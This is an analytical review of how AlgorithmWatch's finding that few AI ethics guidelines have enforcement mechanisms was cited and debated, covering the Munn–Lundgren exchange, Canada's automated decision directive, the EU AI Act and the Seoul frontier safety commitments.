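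In its third review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat identified "critical gaps" and "blind spots" that limited how well the directive supported transparency, accountability and fairness. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, the report on that review by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists peer review, explanations and the timing of published assessments among the challenges. These are partly faults in the rules, so a department could follow them perfectly and still leave people poorly informed. The Board later began a fourth review and wrote guides to help departments comply.

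The Treasury Board does not seem to publish a compliance rate, and nobody can calculate one from the published assessments without knowing how many systems should have been assessed. Canada's experience therefore doesn't show that binding rules work better than voluntary ones. The directive does make some failures easier to spot, because a department has to publish an assessment before it switches a system on. If a journalist knows that a system is in use and can't find its assessment, that is evidence of a breach, even if the Board never punishes anyone.

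## How was the finding received and used?

Other writers repeated AlgorithmWatch's figure of ten, sometimes changing its meaning, and researchers used the inventory to find documents for their own studies. The figure was also relevant to a debate, begun before April 2020, about whether unenforced guidelines are worth having. Luke Munn and Björn Lundgren, who debated this most directly, did not cite the inventory.

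### Repeating the figure

Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena (2024) accurately report in *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* that only ten of more than 160 documents include "practical enforcement mechanisms". They add that "this" prompted a call for AI ethics to move from what to how. They may mean the general lack of enforcement. If they mean the count, the order is wrong, because the paper they cite for that call was already circulating in 2019, before the count.

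Haas and Gießler had complained about missing sanctions, whereas Kijewski and colleagues use the figure to introduce a review of checklists, toolkits and software for applying ethical principles, especially in health care. Such tools can help only developers who want to follow a guideline. An OECD catalogue listed 703 of them by March 2024. Most of the tools in the review were for designing and developing AI systems. Few were for monitoring, auditing or compliance, so the tools have the same gap that AlgorithmWatch found in the guidelines.

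CEPIS, a European federation of computing societies, changed the meaning of the figure by referring to proposals instead of mechanisms. According to its *Analysis calls for practical approach to regulate ethical aspects of AI*, ten of the guidelines included "concrete proposals" for enforcing ethical behaviour. A count of proposals would include some of the documents that AlgorithmWatch labelled recommendations, and could produce a very different total.

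Netidee cited the 2020 article for the lack of enforcement but took its numbers from the database, so it reported eight binding agreements rather than the article's ten. It concluded that protecting human rights would need other approaches, mainly legal ones.

*From principles to doing*, part of the free online course Ethics of AI MOOC, mentions the 160 guidelines and says it is hard to find anyone in AI who doesn't point to their own set. The inventory can't support that claim, because it lists only organisations that have guidelines. Most of the large technology companies that the World Benchmarking Alliance tracks have no public AI principles.

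### Using the inventory as data

Haas and Gießler wanted the database to help researchers, and researchers were already using it before the labels were added. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 major guidelines. Hagendorff found most of them through search engines and academic databases, then checked the inventory for any he had missed and added three. The journal accepted his paper in January 2020, so he must have used the first version of the list. He made his complaints about enforcement, described below, independently of the figure of ten.

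De Laat later used the inventory as one of several lists for finding companies to study. Corrêa and colleagues relied on it more heavily, as the larger of their two starting collections; the other, Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles, had 90 documents. They also treated its gaps as evidence, noting that it listed no documents from Latin America. Their team, mostly based in Brazil, could read Portuguese and Spanish, which helped with that gap.

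Hagendorff, de Laat, and Corrêa and colleagues all took documents or names from the list but judged these for themselves, so AlgorithmWatch's doubtful labels, such as the one for Google's short-lived council, did not carry over into their results. Guidelines that AlgorithmWatch, working from Berlin, had missed could still be absent from their studies unless the researchers looked for them elsewhere.

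Other authors cite AlgorithmWatch for claims unrelated to enforcement. Vică, Voinea and Uszkai (2021), in *The emperor is naked*, cite it and a collection from the AI Ethics Lab for the claim that private companies issued most of the guidelines, but the inventory has slightly more documents from governments than from companies. They cite Hagendorff and a paper by LaCroix and Mohseni for the lack of enforcement, although AlgorithmWatch had a figure for it. Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Politics by Automatic Means?*, cite AlgorithmWatch for the observation that AI ethics tends to sit between economic interests and abstract ethics.

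### Are unenforced guidelines worse than none?

Haas and Gießler asked whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce are "more harmful" than having none, but they did not answer the question. A guideline that changes nothing wastes effort, but it is worse than no guideline only if it also does some damage. Critics have mainly suggested that guidelines delay or prevent laws, or that they use up money and attention that would do more good elsewhere.

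Hagendorff argues that when companies write their own guidelines, they suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough and so discourage binding rules. A company can also point to its membership of a body like the Partnership on AI whenever someone asks how serious it is. This is plausible, but he doesn't identify any law that a guideline stopped or delayed.

He asks whether guidelines affect what people do and answers, "No, most often not." He relies on the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, which he takes to show that a code has almost no effect. That conclusion is too strong for a study in which about a hundred professionals answered hypothetical questions. He gives a better explanation when he says that companies want to sell AI quickly and seldom train developers in ethics or give them the standing to object, so a document with no consequences is easy to ignore.

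He asks for laws, independent audits and institutions that handle complaints. But despite his criticism of enforcement, he gives much more space to technical detail in ethics and to the character of developers, and he thinks ethics should give up its aim to "limit, control, or steer".

Rességuier and Rodrigues (2020), in *AI ethics should not remain toothless!*, also object to using ethics as a substitute for law, which they think invites misuse, especially by industry. They think ethics has "powerful teeth" that the field barely uses because it is stuck on lists of principles. Segerdahl, who recommended the article on Uppsala University's Ethics Blog, writes of an ethics that renews our ability to see the new. If that is the purpose of ethics, adding penalties to a list of principles would not help much, because penalties would be left to the law and ethics would be used to notice problems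 the law doesn't yet address.

The harshest of these critics is Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*. He argues that the principles are too vague to apply, that the industry and the universities that supply it largely ignore ethics, and that breaking a principle has no consequences. About a month after the paper came out, the news site Tech Policy Press published an interview about it (Hendrix (2022), *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*).

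Munn relies on Hagendorff's review of 22 guidelines and on Rességuier and Rodrigues to argue that breaking the guidelines has no consequences. His main example is Google's advisory council, which could review projects but not veto them. AlgorithmWatch had listed the same council as one of its few binding agreements. Munn also cites interviews at five companies that develop AI, where everyone agreed that ethics was important but said that their development work did not take it into account. Five companies is a small sample, but the interviewees had little reason to give that answer if it wasn't true.

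Munn calls the focus on principles a "dangerous distraction" because he says it diverts money and expertise from better work. This is his answer to the question that Haas and Gießler left open, and it is the weakest part of his paper. He doesn't estimate what the guidelines cost or give evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to the work he prefers.

Some of that work even depends on principles. Munn recommends an auditing framework that lets developers check, at each stage, whether a system matches their organisation's principles. He also recommends standard documents that describe datasets and models. De Laat found staff proposing such documents at Google, Microsoft and IBM, the companies that had done the most with their principles.

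### The reply to Munn

Lundgren (2023), in *In defense of ethical guidelines*, agrees that guidelines are toothless on their own but argues that this is no objection to them and that enforcement has to come from elsewhere. A law can leave details for guidelines to fill in, or a company can make a legally binding declaration that it follows a particular guideline and become liable if it doesn't. Guidelines can also develop into technical standards, which can then support regulation. Lundgren's example is IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which was the starting point for several standards. AlgorithmWatch had criticised Facebook, Google and Twitter for not implementing it.

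Lundgren also accuses Munn of cherry-picking bad guidelines. His main counterexample is a guideline with more than 70 requirements. One requires developers to balance explainability against performance according to where a system will operate. Lundgren helped write the guideline, so he knows it well but is not a neutral judge. He has a point about vagueness, because one detailed guideline is enough to show that guidelines don't have to be vague.

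AlgorithmWatch's count would have supported Munn's point about enforcement. The inventory lists so few binding agreements that anyone can find guidelines without sanctions, with no need to cherry-pick. But the count can't settle the dispute, because Munn and Lundgren disagree about whether guidelines should have to enforce themselves, and Lundgren never claimed that they do.

Lundgren's case depends on outside enforcement happening. He compares guidelines to the CE mark, which manufacturers use to certify that their own products meet EU standards. The comparison supports his case less than he suggests, because EU law requires the mark on many products and authorities can take unsafe ones off the market. By contrast, a company is likely to make a binding declaration only if it expects to gain from it.

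Customers could provide that incentive, but the evidence in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is mixed. In the experiment, 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia made choices that showed how much they valued 11 ethical principles in AI systems. On average, people cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency. But the largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility, so a company would be unlikely to lose those customers by neglecting the rest. Carroll and colleagues think businesses should build on what users want, but they also see this group as a reason for stronger regulation.

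Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against both ethics washing by companies and the reaction of critics who come to dismiss moral philosophy itself as public relations or an ivory-tower hobby, which she calls "ethics bashing". She sees ethics as a way to examine which policies are justified, and thinks laws need that scrutiny as much as company codes do. Her warning applies more to Munn's title than to his argument, since his proposals make many moral claims about justice and power. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, raises a related worry that criticizing AI can become a way for people to avoid their own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

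Gießler and Haas opened their background essay on AlgorithmWatch's inventory site by quoting Bietti's draft. The essay is milder than their announcement of the ten. They wrote that nobody should underestimate the effect of guidelines on research and development, because the documents shape what people expect from a technology and which goals they set for it. For example, they said, companies and institutions now discuss algorithmic bias and fairness almost by default when they introduce AI systems.

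This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because scandals and academic research also drew attention to bias, and discussing a problem doesn't fix it. But AlgorithmWatch had already conceded at the launch that outsiders can use a public promise to hold an organisation to account. Its writers therefore give two reasons to think an unenforced guideline can be better than none, both of which depend on people outside the organisation paying attention.

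### The turn to law

The European Union is a good place to check whether guidelines hold off laws. Its expert group finished its guidelines in April 2019, and the Commission proposed a binding AI Act in April 2021. The Act became law in 2024, so the guidelines did not prevent a law, though nobody can say whether one would have come sooner without them.

AlgorithmWatch's finding did not prompt the Commission's move toward binding rules. The Commission's own expert group had asked it to consider such rules in 2019, and it outlined plans for them in a white paper in February 2020, two months before Haas and Gießler announced their count.

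The Act covers much of what Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to make red lines. It bans certain kinds of social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It does not apply to military systems, including autonomous weapons. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while none of the guidelines carried a comparable penalty.

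But a law has this advantage only once it applies. In 2026, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Until then, a company that meets those duties does so voluntarily, much as it would follow a guideline.

Vică and colleagues doubt that governments deserve the trust that critics of ethics washing place in them. One of the three took part in UNESCO's negotiations over its recommendation on AI ethics in April 2021. States had submitted almost 1,000 pages of comments and amendments on the draft, and the authors saw delegates block or support positions for political reasons, with little interest in finding the best argument. They call this "moral diplomacy". UNESCO's text was not binding either, so the episode is better evidence of how states write principles than of how they write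 laws. Still, it gives reason to doubt that rules will be better just because a government wrote them.

Writers were still criticising the lack of enforcement in 2026. O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, points out that there is "no legal demand to be ethical". Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, calls it a misconception that writing ethical principles in a manual is enough, and proposes building enforcement into the software. A separate monitor would check each consequential action and block any that went beyond what people had authorised in advance. Ahn has not built or tested this system.

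Companies also kept making promises of the kind AlgorithmWatch counted. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks from its most advanced models, but could decide for itself which risks were too high, and the text set out no penalty for breaking the promise. The Seoul document would probably count as a voluntary commitment under AlgorithmWatch's labels.
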